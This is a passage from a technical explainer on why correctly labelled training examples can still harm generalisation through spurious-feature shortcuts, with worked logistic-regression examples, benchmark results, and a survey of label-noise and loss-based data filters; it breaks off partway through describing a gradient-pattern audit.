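# Why correctly labelled training examples can harm generalisation and pass through data filters

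## When does a correctly labelled example do harm?

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. A correctly labelled example can still make the model worse on new data, even when the model fits that example almost perfectly. This problem is less obvious than the ones people who assemble training data usually worry about, which are having too little data and having wrong labels.

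Medical imaging is one example, because hospitals often pool their records to get larger training sets. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took four public collections of chest X-rays, ranging from about 100,000 to 243,000 images, and treated each as one hospital. For every ordered pair of hospitals, and for each of nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia, they trained one model on the first hospital alone and another on both, which gave 108 comparisons, each run with three random seeds. They tested both models on held-out X-rays from both hospitals, so one would expect the added data to help, since it came from one of the hospitals in the test.

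The researchers measured accuracy in the worst of four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. Some of the gains in the other comparisons came from having more images. When the researchers cut the pooled set to the size of the original one, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

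Their explanation starts from differences in how common each disease is. Edema appears in 26% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.2% of those in another. Pooling the two makes the hospital a good clue to the diagnosis, although it is no clue within either hospital. Networks easily identify an image's source. One that saw only the central 8-by-8-pixel patch of each image could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

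The pattern of errors fits this account. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the groups where it gives the wrong one. The researchers also tried discarding X-rays without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer, until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. In 45 of the 47 cases, the resulting model did better than one trained on the full pool, though in 12 of those 45 it still did not beat one trained on a single hospital. In 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, discarding X-rays made the model worse.

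It is less certain how many of the labels were correct. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals may have used different labelling standards. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), which used one of the same collections, describes how such differences arise. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and the program that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used for Mount Sinai Hospital in New York counted a disease as present even when the radiologist only raised it as a possibility. The X-ray comparison is therefore good evidence that more data can hurt, but weaker evidence that correctly labelled data can.

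### Features and shortcuts

The usual way to train a classifier is to look for parameters that make the average loss small. The loss, written ℓ, is a number that measures how badly the model's prediction fits an example's label. For a training set S of n examples (x_i, y_i), training looks for

$$\theta(S)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation gives every training example the same weight, regardless of how the model arrives at its answer. In a model that classifies lung scans, a rule based on the lungs and a rule based on the scanner's quirks therefore get the same credit whenever they give the same answer.

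Label noise, meaning training labels that are wrong for the intended task, directly pushes the model towards wrong answers. A correct label cannot do this, so any harm from a correctly labelled example has to come from what the model learns about the input.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, give a simple model of this. They split each input into two parts, x = [x_core, x_spu]. The label y generates x_core, and a second attribute a generates x_spu. Both y and a are either 1 or −1, and they are equal in most of the training set. In the X-ray case, y is the disease and a is the hospital. The signs of disease in the lungs are a core feature because they determine the right label wherever the model will be used. The marks of the hospital are a spurious feature because they go with the label in the training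 set but not reliably where the model will be used. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a spurious feature.

Correctly labelled examples then come in two kinds. On a consistent example (a = y), such as a sick patient from the hospital where the disease is common, the shortcut gives the right answer. On a conflicting example (a = −y), such as a healthy patient from that hospital, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A radiologist checking the labels would find no errors in either kind.

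"Spurious" has a looser meaning here than in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that few rely on causal definitions. Depending on the researcher, a spurious feature may be one that is irrelevant to the task, that a person would not use, that is socially harmful to use, or that fails to generalise. Only the last meaning directly concerns test error. A feature can be non-causal and still dependable. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

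### Harm as a comparison

To say that an example does harm is to compare two models, one trained with it and one trained without it. The comparison also needs a target distribution T, the data on which the model is meant to do well. Write Err_T(θ) for the share of examples from T that a model with parameters θ gets wrong. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, treat the trained model as a function of the subset of data it learned from, and in that notation the harm of an example z is

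$$H_T(z;S)=\mathrm{Err}_T\big(\theta(S)\big)-\mathrm{Err}_T\big(\theta(S\setminus\{z\})\big)$$

The example is harmful when H is positive, meaning the model trained without it has the lower error. Because training involves randomness, each model's error should be an average over several training runs.

The value of H depends on the target, the training procedure and the rest of the training set. The label of z enters the expression because training uses it to compute a loss, but the expression has no term for whether that label is correct or for the final loss on z.

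A made-up case shows how a single correctly labelled example can change which rule is learned. Suppose a learner can choose between only two rules for diagnosing pneumonia, one based on the lungs and one based on the hospital. It picks the rule that makes fewer mistakes on the training set, or the lung rule if they tie. Each rule makes 10 mistakes on 100 X-rays, so the learner picks the lung rule. Now add one X-ray showing a faint but real pneumonia, from the hospital where pneumonia is common. The lung rule misses it and the hospital rule gets it right. The lung rule has now made 11 mistakes and the hospital rule 10, so the learner switches to the hospital rule.

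Suppose the lung rule is wrong for 10% of new patients everywhere. If half the patients at each hospital in the target population have pneumonia, the hospital rule is wrong half the time, and the harm of the added X-ray is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If the hospital rule is wrong for 5% of patients in the target population, the harm is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the added X-ray helps. In both cases, the added X-ray was correctly labelled and the final model classified it correctly.

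A single image seldom makes much difference to a real network, so most experiments measure the effect of whole sets of examples. The definition still applies if z is replaced by a set. Zech and colleagues used real X-rays to test a case close to the made-up one. They drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. In one cohort, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In another, the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

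Training on the lopsided cohort gave a higher AUC on new X-rays from the two training hospitals (0.899 against 0.739), but a lower one on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana (0.641 against 0.732). The gain is well established, but the loss is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for its two AUCs overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819).

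For the regression models it analyses, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. This implies that relying on such a feature can improve results on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used intensive-care records to predict which patients would die. A hospital that had used up its own data could add data from any of 11 others, but doing so did not reliably improve predictions for its own patients. Whether an example is good or bad therefore depends on the data the model will be used on.

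### Worst-group accuracy and three datasets

Average accuracy is a poor way to find this kind of harm. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems about its own work, describes chest X-ray models that ranked among the best at one hospital but among the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, a failure hidden by the second hospital's average.

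Most of the research therefore uses worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort examples into groups by label and spurious feature, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest. They show that the highest group loss equals the loss on the least favourable mixture of the groups. The same holds for error rates, so a model with high worst-group accuracy does well however the groups' proportions change. An example that lowers worst-group accuracy may still raise average accuracy.

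Their paper also set up three tests that later work uses again and again.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so the background is the spurious feature. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often against water and land.

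CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. By the group counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, and neither are 76% of the women. Predicting "not blond" for every man is therefore a strong shortcut, while predicting "blond" for every woman would be wrong most of the time. Blond men are the clearest conflicting examples.

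In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions often used words like "never" or "nobody", so negation words are a spurious feature for contradiction.

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on all three by minimising average loss:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
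|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every group in the training data, including blond men, but misclassified most blond men who were not in the training data.

These datasets are less clean than the table suggests. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that Waterbirds contains landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds, and backgrounds that already contained other birds. After both faults were repaired, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the published 60%. The two figures come from different papers, so differences in training may explain some of the rise, but a good part of the benchmark's reported failure seems to come from data errors.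 Worst-group accuracy on the repaired set was still well below the average of 94%. Some researchers still use the original version, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives results on both.

People disagree about who is blond in CelebA's images. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently label 1,000 of the images, and the annotators disagreed about blond hair on 101. It is doubtful that such images have a single right label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which uses the hair-colour task, repeats the warning about these labels.

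In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is negation words, but they do not seem to be the main reason the worst group is hard. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared an ordinary model with one trained to give every group equal total weight. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the right labels in the worst group. A high value means that the task is hard because of the spurious feature. They got 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. Results on MultiNLI are therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts than results on the other two.

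Neither a correct label nor a low loss guarantees that a training example is useful. The made-up X-ray is enough to establish this in principle, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) assert the same about language models' training text in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such examples occur and how much damage they do. If nearly all harmful examples were mislabelled or hard to fit, checking labels and losses would still catch most of them. Jain and colleagues report that a small number of training examples often causes a disproportionate share of worst-group error, so it is worth finding out what those examples look like.

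## How does a correct example teach the wrong rule?

The mechanism is easy to see in a logistic classifier with two features, one core and one spurious. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts y = 1 if the total is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. Suppose the core feature equals y, so it always matches the label. The spurious feature equals 3a, where a is either 1 or −1, so it is three times as large as the core feature. In 900 of the 1,000 training examples, a equals y. Those 900 are consistent examples and the other 100 are conflicting ones. All 1,000 labels are correct, and the core feature alone is enough to classify every example.

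The margin m of an example is its label times the classifier's total. A positive margin means the classifier is correct, and a larger one means it is more confident. Here m = w_core + 3w_spu on consistent examples and m = w_core − 3w_spu on conflicting ones. The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero as the margin grows.

### One gradient step

The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights changes that loss fastest. Training follows the average gradient downhill, one step at a time. For this loss, a step of size 1 changes the weights by

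$$\Delta w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,y_i x_i,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. An example that the classifier already gets right with confidence therefore adds almost nothing. When both weights are zero, the factor is one half for every example, and the first step works out as follows:

| | From 900 consistent examples | From 100 conflicting examples | Weight after the step |
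|---|---|---|---|
| Core weight | +0.45 | +0.05 | 0.5 |
| Spurious weight | +1.35 | −0.15 | 1.2 |

Each example, whether consistent or conflicting, raised the core weight by 0.0005. Consistent examples also raised the spurious weight by 0.0015 each, while conflicting examples lowered it by the same amount. The spurious weight grew because there were nine times as many consistent examples as conflicting ones. With 100 of each kind, their contributions to the spurious weight would have cancelled out.

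The margin is now 4.1 on consistent examples, of which the spurious feature supplies 3.6, and −3.1 on conflicting ones. The classifier gives the right label a probability of 98% on consistent examples (a loss of 0.016) and 4% on conflicting ones (a loss of 3.14). The consistent examples have correct labels and almost no loss, but they cause the classifier to get every conflicting example wrong.

### Why more training does not always help

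More training does help in this example. At the second step, the loss is large on the conflicting examples and very small on the consistent ones, so the 100 conflicting examples lower the spurious weight by 0.29, while the 900 consistent ones raise it by only 0.04. After ten steps, the weights are 1.53 and 0.48, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples right.

If training continues, the weights keep growing, and their ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here that requires w_core + 3w_spu ≥ 1 and w_core − 3w_spu ≥ 1, so the solution is w_core = 1 and w_spu = 0, which ignores the spurious feature. A single conflicting example would be enough to produce this result. Without any, the solution would be w_core = 0.1 and w_spu = 0.3, and the classifier would depend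 mostly on the spurious feature.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tries to explain why trained networks still rely on the background when an animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel in any setting.

Part of their answer is that training stops too early. They analysed a closely related loss, e^(−m), and showed that the spurious weight does not shrink back to zero. It stalls near

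$$w_{\mathrm{spu}}=\frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where B is the size of the spurious feature and p is the share of consistent examples. In the worked example, this comes to 0.37. The classifier's reliance on the shortcut fades only because the core weight outgrows the spurious one, and the core weight grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. It would take about 100,000 steps for the core feature to contribute ten times as much to the total as the spurious one, and almost 6 billion steps for it to contribute twenty times as much.

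The leftover weight does no harm on data like the training set, but it can cause errors if the spurious feature becomes stronger. After ten steps, a conflicting example with a spurious feature of size 4 would have a margin of about −0.4, so the classifier would get it wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on neural networks by copying images. They built a balanced training set in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that did not. They then added copies of the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information and left the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained on the enlarged set were still less accurate than those trained on the balanced set when the strength of the spurious feature and its link to the label changed. This happened with both handwritten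 digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Both training sets contained the same images, so wrong labels are an unlikely explanation.

### Simple features get in first

The worked example also shows how a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. At the second step, the core weight rises by 0.11, whereas it would rise by 0.38 without the spurious feature. The 900 consistent examples still contain perfect evidence about the core feature, but the classifier already classifies them correctly, so the factor σ(−m) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.016 and they contribute very little to the update.

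*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki et al., 2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

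They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. In the worked example, this penalty would keep the margins of the consistent examples from growing much larger than the others. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. They had to tune four settings to get this result.

Their other well-known result is less relevant to correctly labelled examples, because a quarter of the labels in its dataset, Colored MNIST, are deliberately wrong. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and colour is the spurious feature. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, though the researchers tuned their settings on the test data. The improved network still used the colour shortcut, but it had also learned to use the digit's shape. On images that showed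 only a colour, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's.

In the worked example, the two features differ only in size, but in real images the core feature is often much more complex than the spurious one. Recognising a bird takes more computation than noticing that the picture is mostly blue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find models that rely on the simplest features.

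In one experiment, each training image was a digit stacked on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Networks of four designs reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not affect their answers, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four designs, when trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

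These images included no conflicting examples, so nothing in the training set penalised the shortcut. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues did include some. They generated artificial data in which a simple feature could predict 95% of labels and each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. When they added the simple feature, accuracy fell to between 94% and 95%. The new data came from the same distribution as the training data, so a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the distribution stays the same between training and use. The networks also fitted at least 98% of their training examples, which means they had found some other way to fit most of the exceptions to the simple feature.

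Shah and colleagues built these datasets to make the effect visible, and it is not always this extreme. It may also depend on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, with Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial data, models trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the core feature. But Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam made no difference in their own two-feature example.

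A preference for simple features can also be useful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, on digit images with an added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training data, where the description includes the model itself. A complex feature makes the model longer to describe, so using it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples that it helps predict. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature, or from a simple reliable feature to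 a complex unreliable one.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the worked example, conflicting examples correct the shortcut because the core feature is the only other thing the classifier can use. Real inputs contain many incidental details, such as a particular twig or a scratch on the film. A model can use these details to fit a conflicting example without learning anything that applies to other examples.

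Adding such details to the worked example changes its outcome. Each training example now gets a private feature that is zero on every other example. If the private features have size 10, the maximum-margin weights are 0.79 for the core feature and 0.06 for the spurious one. A new conflicting example has a margin of 0.62, so the classifier gets it right. If the private features have size 30, the weights are 0.32 and 0.17. A new conflicting example then has a margin of −0.18, so the classifier gets all such examples wrong. Both classifiers fit every training example with a margin of exactly 1, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

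In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and gave each group the same total weight in the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new images. Networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly had a worst-group error above 60% on new images, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best large model.

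They argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose noise makes the core feature in the worked example point the wrong way 16% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would have to memorise about 160 of 1,000 examples, while one that used only the shortcut would have to memorise the 100 that conflict with it. Because the shortcut requires less memorisation, a model with room to memorise will tend to rely on it.

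Simulations supported this account. When 90% of the examples were consistent and the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models did best when noise replaced the spurious feature, or when there were equal numbers of consistent and conflicting examples.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear classifiers. If a classifier has enough noise features to memorise training examples, its worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas without them it can be below one quarter. The proof assumes at least 2,000 consistent examples for every conflicting one, which is far more imbalanced than Waterbirds or CelebA.

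A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the core features predict every label. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, in this case, the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more difficult cases. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many examples that agree with it and the core features only for the few that conflict with it.

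The model doesn't have to be very large, either. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. As in the worked example, the core feature had size 1 and always matched the label, while the spurious feature matched it about 90% of the time. The spurious feature had size 10, and the other 298 features were random noise. The classifier fitted the whole training set, with a final loss of around one billionth. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of new consistent examples and about 30% of new conflicting ones.

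Random noise works here much like the private features, because the noise in one example has little in common with the noise in another. If the classifier bases its noise weights on the conflicting examples, the margins of those examples rise in proportion to the number of noise features, while the margins of the others change only by about the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues proved that, when conflicting examples are rare enough and there are enough noise features, the maximum-margin solution relies more on a sufficiently large spurious feature than on the core one, so longer training cannot fix the problem in that setting.

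The proposed remedy is to use losses that push all margins towards the same value. In the worked example, consistent and conflicting examples can have equal margins only if the spurious weight is zero. On several image and language tasks, these losses did as well as or better than methods that need more compute because they train two models in sequence.

### Training against memorisation

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that the combination of a shortcut and memorisation harms generalisation. They trained the same kind of classifier with and without noise features. In both cases, the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as strong as the core feature. Without noise features, the classifier first learned the shortcut, then switched to the core feature once the examples that fit the shortcut had little loss left.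 It did well on new examples whether or not they fit the shortcut. With noise features, the classifier also started with the shortcut, but then memorised the examples that conflicted with it. That brought the training loss to zero, leaving no error to make the classifier learn the core feature. They also prove that, with many noise features and a strong enough spurious one, the classifier's prediction on new inputs approaches the spurious attribute.

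To look for this in a real network, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the network's prediction on each Waterbirds image depended on having that image in the training set. The dependence was greater for birds on unusual backgrounds, as the argument implies. However, a network would also have to memorise the mislabelled birds in Waterbirds.

A model can learn a shortcut without memorising anything. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network that sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal, but a third input usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns the third input first and then makes little progress on the real rule, because examples where the third input matches the label already have large margins. At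 the point when the network would have learned the real rule if the third input carried no information, its accuracy is close to 100% on these examples and close to zero on those where the third input conflicts with the label.

This proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. Memorisation therefore seems to matter most when the training set has enough conflicting examples to correct the model.

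Bayat and colleagues' memorisation-aware training (MAT) starts from predictions that memorisation cannot have influenced. They train two networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages shortcuts. Each network then makes predictions for the other half. A network that relies on the shortcut will usually be wrong about examples there that conflict with it, even if it has memorised those in its own half.

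The researchers then train a new model and add the logarithms of these held-out probabilities to its outputs during training. Suppose the held-out probability of the right label is 5% on a conflicting example. Leaving aside a calibration step, the wrong label starts with a lead of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which the new model has to overcome. On a consistent example with a held-out probability of 95%, the right label starts with the same lead. Learning the shortcut again would therefore do little to reduce the loss, most of which now comes from examples on which the shortcut fails.

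They tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. These are the results when they used group labels in a separate validation set to choose the settings:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, MAT | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
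| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Without any group labels, MAT's gain in worst-group accuracy was still large on CelebA (from 54.3% to 89.9%) but nearly vanished on CivilComments (from 67.2% to 68.1%). Two competing methods did better than MAT on Waterbirds, with published figures above 90%. The results are good evidence that held-out predictions are useful, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the original failures, because MAT also changes how much each example contributes to training.

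Memorisation is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues trained regression models on targets with added noise, so no model could fit the data perfectly by learning the true function alone. When the incidental details in the inputs were faint, the models learned the true function and used the details only to fit the noise, so predictions on new inputs stayed accurate. When the details were ten times stronger, the models used them in place of part of the true function, and predictions got worse.

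## What do label-noise and loss-based filters test for?

People who clean a training set usually look for wrong labels, because they expect mislabelled examples to do the harm. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the assumption that correctly labelled examples improve generalisation, whether easy or hard to learn, and mislabelled ones hurt it. This assumption fails in the two-feature example, where 900 correctly labelled examples teach a classifier to rely on the spurious feature, so finding the wrong labels is not always the same as finding the harmful examples.

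A filter can fail at its own task by missing wrong labels. Even if it finds every wrong label, it can still keep correctly labelled examples that do harm. Researchers have made a lot of progress on finding wrong labels, but this does not help detect harmful examples with correct labels.

### How the filters decide

The simplest filter keeps the examples with the smallest loss. It relies on the fact that networks usually fit patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual exceptions. A wrong label is normally an exception, so a small loss early in training suggests that the label is correct.

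Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned this idea into a training method that uses two networks. For each small batch of examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each network updates its parameters using the examples that the other one selected.

The swap matters because a network that chose its own training examples would reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks with different random starting points make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

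In epoch T (an epoch is one pass through the training set), each network selects a share R of the batch:

$$R(T)=1-\tau\,\min\!\left(\frac{T}{10},\,1\right)$$

Here τ is the share of labels assumed to be wrong. If τ is 45%, the networks use nearly the whole batch at first and only 55% of it from the tenth epoch on. The aim is to drop the wrong labels before the networks memorise them. Han and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after mislabelling 45% of the images of each digit as one particular other digit. Test accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. They set τ to the true noise rate, which someone with a real dataset would have to estimate.

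Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid the problem of memorisation in a different way. They split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so no model judges a label that it has already seen. They then set a threshold for each class j:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

X_j is the set of examples labelled j, and p̂(j; x) is the predicted probability that x belongs to class j. The threshold for class j is therefore the model's average confidence in that label across the examples that carry it. If an example is labelled "leopard" but its predicted probability of being a jaguar reaches the jaguar threshold, the method counts it as a mislabelled jaguar. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. The user then removes the suspected errors and trains a new model, giving more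 weight to classes that lost many examples.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but these chances are the same for every leopard image. The assumption would fail if, for example, annotators mistook landbirds for waterbirds mainly when the photograph showed water.

The method of Pleiss and colleagues follows each example through training. Let z_i be the network's raw output for class i, before it is turned into a probability. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average, over T epochs, of the gap between the output for the given label and the highest output for any other class:

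$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{i\neq y}z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

With two classes, the expression in brackets is the margin from the two-feature example. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", its gradient pushes the network towards "dog", while the gradients from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The margin stays low or negative until the network memorises the picture.

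To set the AUM threshold for flagging an example, Pleiss and colleagues assign a random sample of the training images to an extra, made-up class. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them. They stop training when the learning rate is first reduced, before the network has memorised much, and flag every other example whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile for the reassigned images. A second run reassigns a different sample so that the images reassigned in the first run can also be checked.

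Some of the filtering method's results cast doubt on the assumption that every correctly labelled example helps. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method dropped 13% of the images when no label noise had been added, and test error fell by 1.2 percentage points. With 20% of the labels randomised, a network trained on the filtered data had an error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for one trained on all the images whose labels had not been randomised. CIFAR-100's own labelling errors may explain part of these differences, but removing some correctly labelled images may also have helped.

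A fourth score, EL2N, comes from work on making training sets smaller. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the average size of the prediction error early in training:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with a 1 for the given label and 0 everywhere else. The score runs from 0 when the model confidently predicts the given label to about 1.41 when it confidently predicts a different one. Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten training runs.

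"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" scores each training example by EL2N, the size of the model's error on it early in training. It drops the examples with the lowest scores, whereas a noise filter drops those with the highest. Removing half of CIFAR-10 this way did not reduce test accuracy. The paper's rationale is that the size of an example's gradient limits how much the example can change the loss on any other example in one training step, and that EL2N approximates this size. This limit applies equally to helpful and harmful changes, so a high score means that an example may have a large effect, but doesn't indicate whether the effect is helpful.

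When Paul and colleagues kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was best if they left out roughly the 500 highest-scoring images. When they had randomised 10% of the labels, they had to leave out more to get the best accuracy. They say some of the highest-scoring images have wrong labels, while others show their subject from an odd angle or against a non-standard background. A waterbird on land also has a non-standard background.

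### How well the filters find wrong labels

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show how much these methods depend on timing. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and other datasets with known labelling errors. In the noisiest human-labelled version, about 40% of the labels were wrong. After two epochs of training on that version, ranking the examples by loss separated wrong labels from right ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, the AUC had dropped to 0.76, and the network's predictions disagreed with only 0.6% of all the labels.

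Once a model has fitted a wrong label, that example also has a low loss. Its gradient shrinks along with the loss, and so does its self-influence, an estimate of how strongly training on an example affects the model's loss on that same example. Gradient size and self-influence both had an AUC of about 0.75 after 40 epochs.

Li and colleagues found that the pattern of the gradient holds up better than its size. Their audit works on a network that has already finished training:

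1. For each example, compute the gradient for the parameters in some of the network's later layers, ignore the signs, and scale the values so that they add up to one. This gives the share of the change that would fall on each parameter.
2. Average these patterns over all examples with the same label.
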